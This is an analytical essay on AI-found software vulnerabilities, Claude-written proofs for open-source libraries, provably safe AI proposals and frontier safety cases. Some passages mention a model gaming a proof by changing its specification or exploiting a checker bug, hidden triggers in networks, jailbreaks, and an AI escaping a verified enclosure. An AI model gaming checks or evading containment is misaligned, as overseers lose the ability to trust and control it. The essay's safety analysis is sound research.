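In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Its own search of open-source projects shows how many such findings survive outside checking. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives figures that Echo, a software supply-chain company, compiled:

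| Stage on 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed | 1,726 |
| Reports that maintainers received | 1,596 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 |
| Repairs | 97 |
| Published security advisories | 88 |

(Echo puts the number of projects at 281, while reports in May gave more than 1,000 for the same 23,019 candidates.)

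The glossary of Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of findings defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has yet checked. The firms confirmed 90.8% of the candidates they reviewed, but Echo warns that they probably did not receive a random sample. The total would be about 21,000 real flaws if the same rate held for the unreviewed candidates, and about 12,000 if only half of those were real.

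Even Anthropic's confirmed rate needs careful interpretation, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. In November Anthropic lowered its totals for reported and acknowledged findings, mainly because many reports were duplicates.

The model also overstated how serious some flaws were. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89% of 198 reports. By late May, 27 flaws had public identifiers and ratings from maintainers or independent scorers. These ratings differed from the model's in 14 cases, and the model's was too high in 13 of them. The maintainers and scorers agreed with only one of its eight "critical" ratings. Another of the eight was for a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates tasks across computers. Its maintainers rated the flaw "low" because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.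 Maintainers know how people install and use their software, which the source code alone often does not show.

Repairs came much more slowly than discoveries. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws disclosed to them by May. Each fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The share fixed was low partly because many of the reports were recent. The problem extends beyond Anthropic's programme. In Echo's July survey of more than 80 American security leaders, 37% said that the biggest barrier to safer software supply chains was finding more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% said they would next invest in more detection.

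Slow repairs are more dangerous when attackers can work quickly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and it succeeded in 181. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice. Anthropic ran the test without the browser's other defences, and nobody outside the company has repeated it.

### What a clean testing record is worth

Where attackers can search differently from the testers, Mythos Preview's results weaken developers' common argument that a program is safe enough because people have tested it for years and now find very little. FFmpeg's testing record was good evidence that another fuzzer would struggle to find anything, but not that a model that reads code would, because inputs that random testing rarely produces may not be hard to find by reasoning.

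The price of a search matters as well. An attacker who cares only about money should pay for another run if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the run finds a usable flaw, V is what the flaw is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of the run. The OpenBSD search cost up to $20 a run and found one flaw of that severity in a thousand runs. On those figures, the search pays for any attacker who would gain more than $20,000. One success is thin evidence for p, which could easily be several times higher or lower. But if a new model doubled p at the same price, the threshold would fall to $10,000 without any change to OpenBSD's code. Defenders can push p back down by running the same search first and repairing what they find.

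The AI model Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used, Swedish-led tool for transferring data, but the project accepted only one, of low severity. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. He still considers AI tools in general much better than traditional code analysers. Several of them had already helped curl remove two or three hundred bugs, so there may have been little left to find.

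By the old argument, therefore, software that defenders have searched for bugs with current models and then repaired should be hard to attack with the same models. But this evidence goes out of date sooner than a fuzzing record used to, because a much better model may arrive within months.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, because developers can use the models to fix bugs before releasing new code. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term. The forecast depends on fixes reaching users, and the backlog is a reason to doubt that they will.

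Anthropic has argued that hunting for flaws one at a time scales poorly and never guarantees security. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study of 25 projects in which Claude looked for code that attackers could reach unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, people who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before OpenSSH checked whether the feature was switched on. After Anthropic's report, the developers made about 20% of the code unreachable without logging in. This protects users from every flaw in that code, including undiscovered ones, but only against attackers without an account.

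### AI review for logic errors

Memory checkers cannot detect logic bugs, such as the one that made OpenSSL mark rejected certificates as trusted. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work.

Anthropic's researchers compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic* identifies this method as agentic code review, in which a model explores the program instead of commenting on a fragment of it. The model needed no human guidance or external tools.

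If this result holds up, developers won't need to write a reference model to look for a kind of flaw that most fuzzers miss. Someone still has to decide whether a reported behaviour is wrong, since the rule it breaks may not be written down. The researchers tested their methods partly on past logic bugs, which is a weaker test than finding new ones. Carlini and colleagues had warned that a model may have memorised an old vulnerability from its training data.

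Some companies now use AI to review code changes before adding them to a program. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* describes a service that costs $15 to $25 per review. When Anthropic began using it internally, the share of changes that received substantial comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many bugs the service missed.

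*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that the team behind Anthropic's programming tool now tries to minimise human review time without increasing incidents or reversed changes. Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code. Several Claude agents search each change for bugs, and others vote on which findings to report. Between June and September 2026 the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

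These results are encouraging for everyday reliability but are weaker evidence about security. Engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and Heartbleed caused no visible problem for two years.

The developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that every reviewer in this process is the same model. In paddo's work, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. The figure comes from one person's logs, and paddo may have asked for a second opinion mainly on risky changes. A fair test would also have Claude review the same changes again, since some of the benefit may come from looking twice. But the objection is reasonable, because the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs, and copies of one model have more in common than separate teams of programmers.

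### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

When an AI reviewer approves a change, nobody else can confirm that it missed nothing. If a model writes a proof instead, a proof checker can confirm that the proof is valid. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

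In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, published a large test of this idea. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so each already had at least one fuzz test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method, which works roughly like this:

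1. Researchers take an existing fuzz test, including its harness.
2. They compile it into a program for RISC-V, an open processor design.
3. They state a theorem about every input smaller than 64 MB. The program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code).
4. Claude writes a proof for the proof assistant Rocq.
5. Rocq's kernel, the small core that makes the final check, accepts or rejects the proof.

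If the program had a bug that made the theorem false, Claude could repair the code and prove the theorem for the repaired version.

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tries 10,000 inputs a second tests about three trillion in ten years, a 13-digit number. The theorem covers every possible input, but it uses the same definition of failure as the fuzzer. So an attempt to prove such a theorem would not have exposed OpenSSL's certificate error unless somebody had added an assertion about it.

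Starting from a fuzz test also avoids much of the trouble with specifications. Every proof is about the same simple property, so people can review its general statement once instead of working out what each of the 123 libraries should do. They still have to check that each harness exercises the important parts of its library.

### The size of the proofs and the bugs behind them

The total length given in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) works out to an average of about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points. *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines.

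A typical proof by Claude is three times as long as seL4's original proof, which covered 8,700 lines of C, and it establishes much less. Part of the reason is that one line of C can become many machine instructions. At the seL4 team's pace, 180 million lines of proof would have taken roughly 18,000 person-years, but people would have written shorter proofs, so the line count is a poor measure of how much work the model saved.

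Nobody can read proofs of this length, so people who rely on them have to trust the checker and the statement of the theorem. This is a problem in mathematics too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports on a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines long in Lean, that an Anthropic researcher announced in November 2026. Programmers have written several independent versions of Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, to guard against bugs in any one of them. The same precaution would make sense for software proofs, because a model that keeps trying until a checker accepts its proof might accidentally find a bug in the checker instead of a valid argument.

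The attempt to prove these libraries correct also exposed hundreds of bugs, by РБК-Україна's account, some of which fuzzers had missed for years. They included:

- a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and lead to writing outside a buffer
- an error in an image decoder that appeared only with almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory
- a read outside a buffer that depended on the order of certain file operations
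- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML
- a logic error that bypassed a restriction on loading files

The image decoder shows the advantage over fuzzing most clearly. Fuzzers seldom try inputs that large because big files slow them down, whereas a proof has to cover large inputs as well as small ones. The bugs are also direct evidence that continuous fuzzing had not made these libraries safe.

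### What the theorems leave out

The proofs cover only the chosen entry points, about 3% as many as Anthropic uses when it tests its models on OSS-Fuzz projects. A library may have other functions that no proved harness calls. The theorems also do not cover whether a program gives the right answer or leaks secrets through its timing.

The model of the computer is also narrow. It covers single-threaded programs that include all their libraries in one file and use a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor with a simplified version of Linux. A proof about the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted base, but only for that program. Most phones and servers use ARM or Intel-compatible processors, so they run different machine code. The libcrux bug, which affected only certain ARM processors, shows that an error can go unnoticed in the code for one platform.

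If Claude had to repair a library first, the library's users benefit only after the maintainers accept the repair and a new version reaches them. Anthropic is publishing proofs for programs that needed no changes, specifications it could not prove, and parts of the trusted base. Outsiders can therefore recheck the proofs and inspect some of the failures.

The work took a few weeks. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of earlier proofs to reduce the cost for critical components. If AI cut the extra cost of proof in the earlier break-even example from $3 million to $300,000, proof would break even at a breach cost of $7.5 million instead of $75 million. If better attackers also raised the chance of a breach to 15% without proof and 2% with it, the break-even breach cost would fall to about $2.3 million. Many more programs would then be worth proving, if people could also specify them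 cheaply.

The other main source of work has been updating proofs when the code changes. Claude produced new proofs for the versions it had repaired, which suggests that it can handle small changes. It is less clear whether it could maintain a library's proofs through years of releases, because a redesign can make old invariants false, as the seL4 team found.

Progress on long proofs has been fast. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal verification company Galois, reported that Claude could complete many complex steps but needed an expert to act as its "project manager". More recently, Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic says the proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. This shows that Claude can sustain work on a very long proof, but mathematicians had already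 published a proof of the theorem, and its statement was not in doubt. Software often has neither an existing proof nor a settled specification.

### The Signal protocol in half a day

Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had earlier taken three specialists five months.

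Fifteen months of specialist work would cost $225,000 at an assumed $15,000 a month, or 450 times as much. But the first team may have had to decide what to prove, discover which statements were false, and find a workable structure for the argument. A tool that started from the team's specification or intermediate results would have skipped the hardest part. Even a tool without that material might have benefited from published work on Signal in its training data. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the cost of repeating a proof than of producing the first one.

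Repeating proofs with little effort would still be valuable, because engineers have to do something similar whenever they rewrite a program for speed, move it to another language or repair a proof after an update. Inc. Russia notes that Apple has verified a cryptographic library but has to be cautious about updating it because the checks take so long. A tool that completed them in half a day would remove much of that delay.

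### Bugs after verification

Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, remains sceptical. According to Inc. Russia, his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the code. He also points out that a proof cannot protect against hardware failures or user mistakes.

His experience is consistent with earlier bugs found in verified software, such as the memory error reported on kirancodes.me in the runtime that lean-zip depends on. A company therefore cannot simply cancel its testing budget to pay for proof.

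Cheaper bug-finding may make the two methods easier to combine, because a company can afford to search the small unproved parts many times with several models. If the proof is sound, attackers also have to look for bugs in those parts.

### When AI writes the specification

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proofs and now lead the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security.

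Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that sorts a list, specify what the program should do, and prove that it meets the specification. The model specifies that each item in the result must be no smaller than the one before. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the checker will accept the proof. The specification should also have required the result to contain exactly the original items. Most programmers would notice this omission, but they might miss a similar one in a hundred pages of access rules.

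The danger is greatest when one model writes both the code and the specification. If the model misinterprets the request, it can make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed, as it did when Amazon's engineers left out milliseconds.

Supporters of AI-written proof reply that a specification is usually much shorter than a proof, so people can concentrate on reviewing it. They can also test it on examples, including some that it should reject, or compare it with an older program that users already trust. General properties such as "never crashes" need little specification. These are good answers for sorting, file formats and published standards, but they help less with a new product, for which there are no trusted examples and nobody has fully decided what the software should do.

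Writing a specification can also expose mistakes in a design, a benefit developers could lose by delegating the work to an AI model. Engineers at Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, set out to verify a set of rules meant to ensure that accounts could always pay their fees. While modelling the rules in Rocq and trying to prove that they worked, the engineers found a mistake in the design before anybody had implemented it. An AI model might have exposed the same mistake, but it might also have changed the specification until it could complete a proof. Developers can guard against this by approving the specification first and forbidding the model to change it without their consent.

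### Evidence from companies with something to sell

Most of the people making these claims have a financial interest in them. Anthropic sells the model that finds flaws and services that help repair them, and Theorem specialises in verification. The researcher behind the Signal result joined &Truth, a start-up that has raised $70 million to automate formal verification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, quotes its co-founder Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, as saying that AI has made something possible "that was not possible before". The sceptics have financial interests too, since Antithesis sells testing and Proofcraft sells the work of human proof experts.

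Outsiders can check some of these claims more easily than others. Anyone with a published proof and enough computing power can check it in Rocq without trusting Anthropic, though they must also examine the theorem and the model of the computer. Bug counts are harder to check while the flaws remain secret. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that it can later prove it has not altered the description, but the fingerprint cannot show that the flaw is real or serious. Readers need the judgement of maintainers for that, because maintainers have no product to promote. The maintainers of curl have rejected four of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in it.

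## Proposals to require proof for AI systems

The proofs Claude wrote for open-source libraries cover ordinary code, but some researchers want developers to prove that AI systems themselves are safe before anyone uses them. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

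Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set automatically during training. Nobody writes down the rules a network follows, so developers judge it mainly by testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a trigger in a network where no practical test would find it.

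### The argument for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could accept code from an AI they do not trust, provided that the AI supplies a proof with it. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot prove a false statement in a sound system of logic, and a short program can check a proof that took enormous effort to find. The checker for one proof language, Metamath, has about 300 lines of Python. George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in 1998. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the idea to hardware. Chips would not run any program that lacked a proof of compliance with agreed rules, and would erase their secret keys if anyone tampered with the hardware.

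They argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful, malicious AI may find that way.

This is correct for a fully described computer, but a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, about 10^2466, and the shortest proof might be far too long to write down, so failing to find one is not evidence of a flaw. The theorem also applies to the description of the computer, not the machine itself, and Spectre exploited parts of real processors that seL4's description left out.

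Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposed rule with drug approval, and in a talk called *Provably Safe AI* Tegmark suggested banning AGI that lacks at least a quantitative safety bound. But drug companies satisfy regulators with clinical trials, which are tests on a sample of patients. The comparison is a good argument for making developers supply evidence before release, but it does not support accepting only proof.

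### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, allow for weaker guarantees than full proof. Their scheme has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a method that shows how reliably the AI meets the specification within the world model, with evidence that others can check.

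They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: human judges' intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
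| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: fuzzing | 10: a guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read |

By their account, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a search can stop early and still report how much it left uncovered. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and full proof is the case where that bound is zero. A proof of 750,000 lines, the average for Claude's library proofs, could reach level 9 but not level 10.

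The scheme also allows for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably stays safe in the model for n steps should stay safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an ε of one in a million, this is about 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. Somebody has to justify the value of ε, which is hard when an attacker, or the AI itself, may be looking for situations where the model is wrong.

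Testing can also produce an estimate of how often a system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The zero-failure formula from aviation gives only 63% confidence in that claim, and 99% confidence would take 4.6 million miles without a failure. Both figures hold only while other drivers and conditions stay the same.

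Because the world may differ from the model, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if the model's predictions fail. Littlewood and Rushby proposed a similar monitor for aircraft. Operators could also approve an AI for a limited time and verify it again before renewing the approval, so that each proof has to cover only a short period.

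### A DNA synthesizer that refuses certain orders

Dalrymple and colleagues' easier early targets include DNA synthesizers (machines that make DNA to order) that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Experts could compile a list of dangerous sequences, and the machine's control program could compare each order with the list and start production only if it finds no match. A proof could cover every possible order, as the proof of Amazon's authorization engine covers every request.

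The same paper also describes a more ambitious system, an AI that would verify that a sequence's "risk of harmful applications" stays below a cautious limit. The two versions need very different evidence:

| | Refuse listed sequences | Refuse harmful sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Never make a sequence on the list | Never make a sequence whose risk exceeds the limit |
| World model | The control program and the machine it operates | The machine, and how molecules cause disease |
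| What the verifier shows | No order can bypass the comparison | The estimated risk is never lower than the true risk |
| Main remaining weakness | The list may be incomplete, or someone may alter the machine | Nobody has an adequate model of disease |

Engineers could probably build the left-hand version with existing methods. It would prevent the machine from making pathogens on the list, but it could not recognise new ones.

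### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proof is unlikely to give strong protection against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His main objection is that a proof is about symbols and cannot guarantee what happens in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in its landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson says about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

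Omohundro replied that engineers build bridges that stand for many decades by following rules based on well-tested models. If an AI designed a bridge, it could supply a proof that the design follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or an expert. A critic answered that the rules work because builders want their bridges to stand, and that a builder who wanted a collapse could obey every rule and still cause one. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was why people need better formal models. The critic's point is the stronger one for now, because a system can meet its requirements and still cause a disaster, as Boeing's MCAS did.

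Dickson also objects that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be just as hard to get. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

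A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked the wrong proposal, because Dalrymple and colleagues wrote about machines that refuse certain pathogens. Dickson's criticism does not affect a machine that checks for pathogens on a list, but it does apply to the system that estimates risk and to Tegmark and Omohundro's demand that new biological designs be "provably safe for humans".

A safe decision does not always need a precise prediction. A synthesizer could be restricted to sequences that experts have already approved. This needs no simulation of the body, but researchers would have to wait for a review before making anything new. Cautious assumptions can also replace a model of human behaviour. Suppose a robot arm takes at most half a second to detect a person crossing a line and stop, and nobody moves faster than two metres a second. If the line is more than a metre beyond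 the arm's reach, the moving arm cannot touch anyone, whatever they intend. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, in which the verifier checks every behaviour in a set instead of predicting which one will occur. The guarantee no longer holds if somebody runs faster or the sensor breaks.

For some harms, nobody can write a specification. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must not produce misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, and the chatbot's designers cannot know where its answers will appear. The only cautious limit comparable to the robot's stopping distance is for the chatbot to refuse to answer.

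Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex. They reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because outsiders can then challenge the assumptions. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, people should be able to build sufficiently accurate world models. This does not follow, because a model accurate enough for one of an attacker's plans to work may not be accurate enough to support a guarantee that covers every plan.

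Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, and events since 2024 support that prediction. Claude's library proofs, for example, needed very little specification.

Most of this disagreement disappears if the goal is secure infrastructure. In his replies, Omohundro said he mainly wanted software, hardware and institutions that a hostile AI could not exploit, and did not expect proof to be usable soon for judging DNA or detecting bad thoughts in neural networks. Dickson also expects verified code to be valuable in power plants and water treatment. But the 2023 paper had proposed much more, including drones that would not fly without proof of safety.

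### Checking which model gave the answer

Dickson's final objection is that a customer cannot tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine could contain a hidden part or a manufacturing defect, so inspectors would have to examine it repeatedly. The customer cannot examine the machine at all if the model runs on a distant server.

Cryptography can partly solve the problem for online models. *Sable* (2026) describes how a provider can publish a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint, and then attach to each answer evidence that those weights produced it from the customer's prompt. Earlier systems handled models with up to 13 billion weights and took up to 15 minutes per run.

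Proving every step takes a lot of computation, so *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes proving only a sample. The provider first commits to the intermediate results of the whole computation, and only then has to prove the sampled parts. If a computation has 80 parts and eight are sampled at random, a provider that cheated in only one part has a 10% chance of being caught, and one that cheated in half of them has a 99.7% chance. The paper reports measurements on models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, which was run once.

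This evidence shows which computation took place, but not whether the answer is safe. It also does not help with a DNA synthesizer, where Dickson's point about inspection still holds.

### Proving what a neural network does

People discussing proof for AI often confuse a neural network, the ordinary code that an AI writes, and the infrastructure around it. The network is by far the hardest to prove anything about. A small example shows why. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and has two units. One outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two results, so its output is the absolute value of x, which can never exceed 1.

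A quick analysis that tracks only the range of each unit gives an upper limit of 2 for the sum, because each unit can reach 1. The verifier can prove the correct limit by treating positive and negative values of x separately, because only one unit is active in each case. But every further unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such units could have 2^300 cases, about 2 × 10^90. Verification tools can skip many of them, but large language models have far more units and more complicated arithmetic.

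In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker, who maintained the widely used testing library Hypothesis, says that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large for current tools to verify usefully. Computers also round numbers as they calculate, so a proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers may not apply to the running model.

Researchers can sometimes shorten a proof by first working out how a network does its task. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on very small versions of the networks behind language models. The computation required still grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, so a network 100 times as wide could need up to a million times as much computation. Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on using formal methods to secure AI, considers this roughly a negative result and calls proofs about the learned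 network itself a "nonstarter". Tegmark and Omohundro also think language models are too messy to verify easily.

More computing power would not supply the missing specification. A verifier might prove that a model's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but the model's advice could still be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore focus on checking the AI's output before it takes effect. They note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. A short program can reject every illegal move, even if nobody understands how the player chooses its moves, but it cannot tell whether a legal move is good.

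### Turning learned behaviour into verified code

Tegmark wants developers to use powerful networks only to discover methods. They would then extract the method as ordinary code, prove that the code meets a specification, and deploy that code instead of the network. His group tried this on a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool analyzed the network and produced Python code that did the same thing. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the method adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

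Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reports progress on a related task he calls vericoding, in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the code and the proof. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures do not show how much the language mattered. On tasks where people supplied the code and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

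These results support using AI to write verified programs, but they are weak evidence for extraction. Addition has an obvious specification, and programmers already knew how to write it. Nobody has a comparable specification for giving good medical advice or recognising a face. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to write more of their knowledge as code. He compares this to asking a scientist who has worked out how to fly a rocket to write a program that steers it, instead of steering it in person. But people can recognise faces without being able to explain how, and no result yet shows that more intelligent networks would avoid this problem.

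Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that extracted code need not perform worse than the network, because a network's main advantage is in learning. The Hypothesis developer doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it doesn't, companies will have a strong incentive to keep using networks. The developer adds that a tool that only answers questions can easily become an agent, since a user can ask it what to do next, run the answer, and repeat.

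### Verifying what surrounds the AI

The software around an AI is a more practical target for proof. It includes the servers that run the model, the programs that limit its access, and the systems it might attack. Dougherty hopes to make this infrastructure hard to break, but does not claim that anyone can write human values into a specification and prove that an AI follows them. In one arrangement Dougherty favours, an AI could affect the outside world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification from human overseers.

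Attackers can still exploit a bad specification or side channels such as timing, so Dougherty treats proof as one of several layers of defence and thinks that an AI far more intelligent than people could probably escape even from a verified enclosure. The plan also assumes that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. The library proofs make this assumption more plausible, but even if it is wrong, proofs that are easy to produce would still be useful against ordinary attackers.

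In 2026, Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland began Keystone, a project that applies this approach to the software that serves language models. Such software often handles requests from many customers on one graphics processor, so a flaw could interrupt the service for everyone or reveal one customer's data to another. The researchers plan to use AI to build a verified version of this software.

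Serving software has an unusually clear specification because a language model calculates its next token, a word or part of a word, as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Servers use shortcuts to save time, such as processing requests in groups and keeping earlier results for prompts that begin the same way. Keystone's proof would have to show that these shortcuts do not change the function.

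Rounding complicates the specification. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. *Sable* notes that a server's results can vary with how it groups requests and orders additions, and that one different token can change all the text that follows. The specification must therefore fix the order of the arithmetic or state how much variation it allows. *Vosti* (2026) is about specifying and verifying servers that always produce the same output from the same input.

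Sharing stored results between customers may also leak information, because an unusually fast reply may reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. A proof that the server returns the right tokens would not rule out this leak, because the specification does not cover response time. A verified server would also still deliver any dangerous advice the model gives.

### ARIA's change of direction

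Keystone's money comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple worked at ARIA, and the programme began with ambitions close to those of guaranteed safe AI. Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, now directs it. She says in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields.

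In an interview in November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team for Technical Area 2, one of the programme's main parts. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the original version of that part as cancelled. ARIA's work on mathematical tools had concentrated on controlling physical systems, and ARIA widened it to include verifying software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that ARIA updated the programme's plan again in May 2026 to focus on these tools and on cybersecurity, because AI was advancing rapidly.

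A new Technical Area 2 is meant to find out which security-critical systems people can verify with AI's help. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified systems, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them. The attacking team matters because it can look for weaknesses in the specifications and hardware that the proofs assume are correct. The call for builders has since become rolling, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026, and ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through it.

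ARIA stopped the earlier work while it was still choosing whom to fund, so its decision does not show that guarantees about AI behaviour are impossible. But one of the main public programmes in this field now funds the kind of proof that already works, for software whose specification people can write down.

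## Tests and safety cases for frontier AI

Nobody can write a complete specification of how a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, should behave, so developers train and release these models with only partial assurance. They test what a model can do and how it behaves, let some outsiders examine it, and monitor it in use. Some now try to combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but debate about using them for frontier AI is still young.

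### What a model can do and what it will do

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous when asked, such as breaking into a company's network. A behaviour test measures whether it does harmful things that nobody asked for, such as deceiving its user or exceeding its permissions.

If a model cannot do the dangerous thing, its developer doesn't have to show that it is well behaved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calls this an "inability" argument in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. The accompanying paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), builds one about hacking in roughly these steps:

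1. List the ways in which the model could help to cause harm.
2. For each, choose test tasks that stand in for the real attack.
3. Decide which tools and how much help the model will have.
4. Run the tests and argue from the results to the claim.

A failed task is good evidence of inability only if the testers gave the model as much help as an attacker would.

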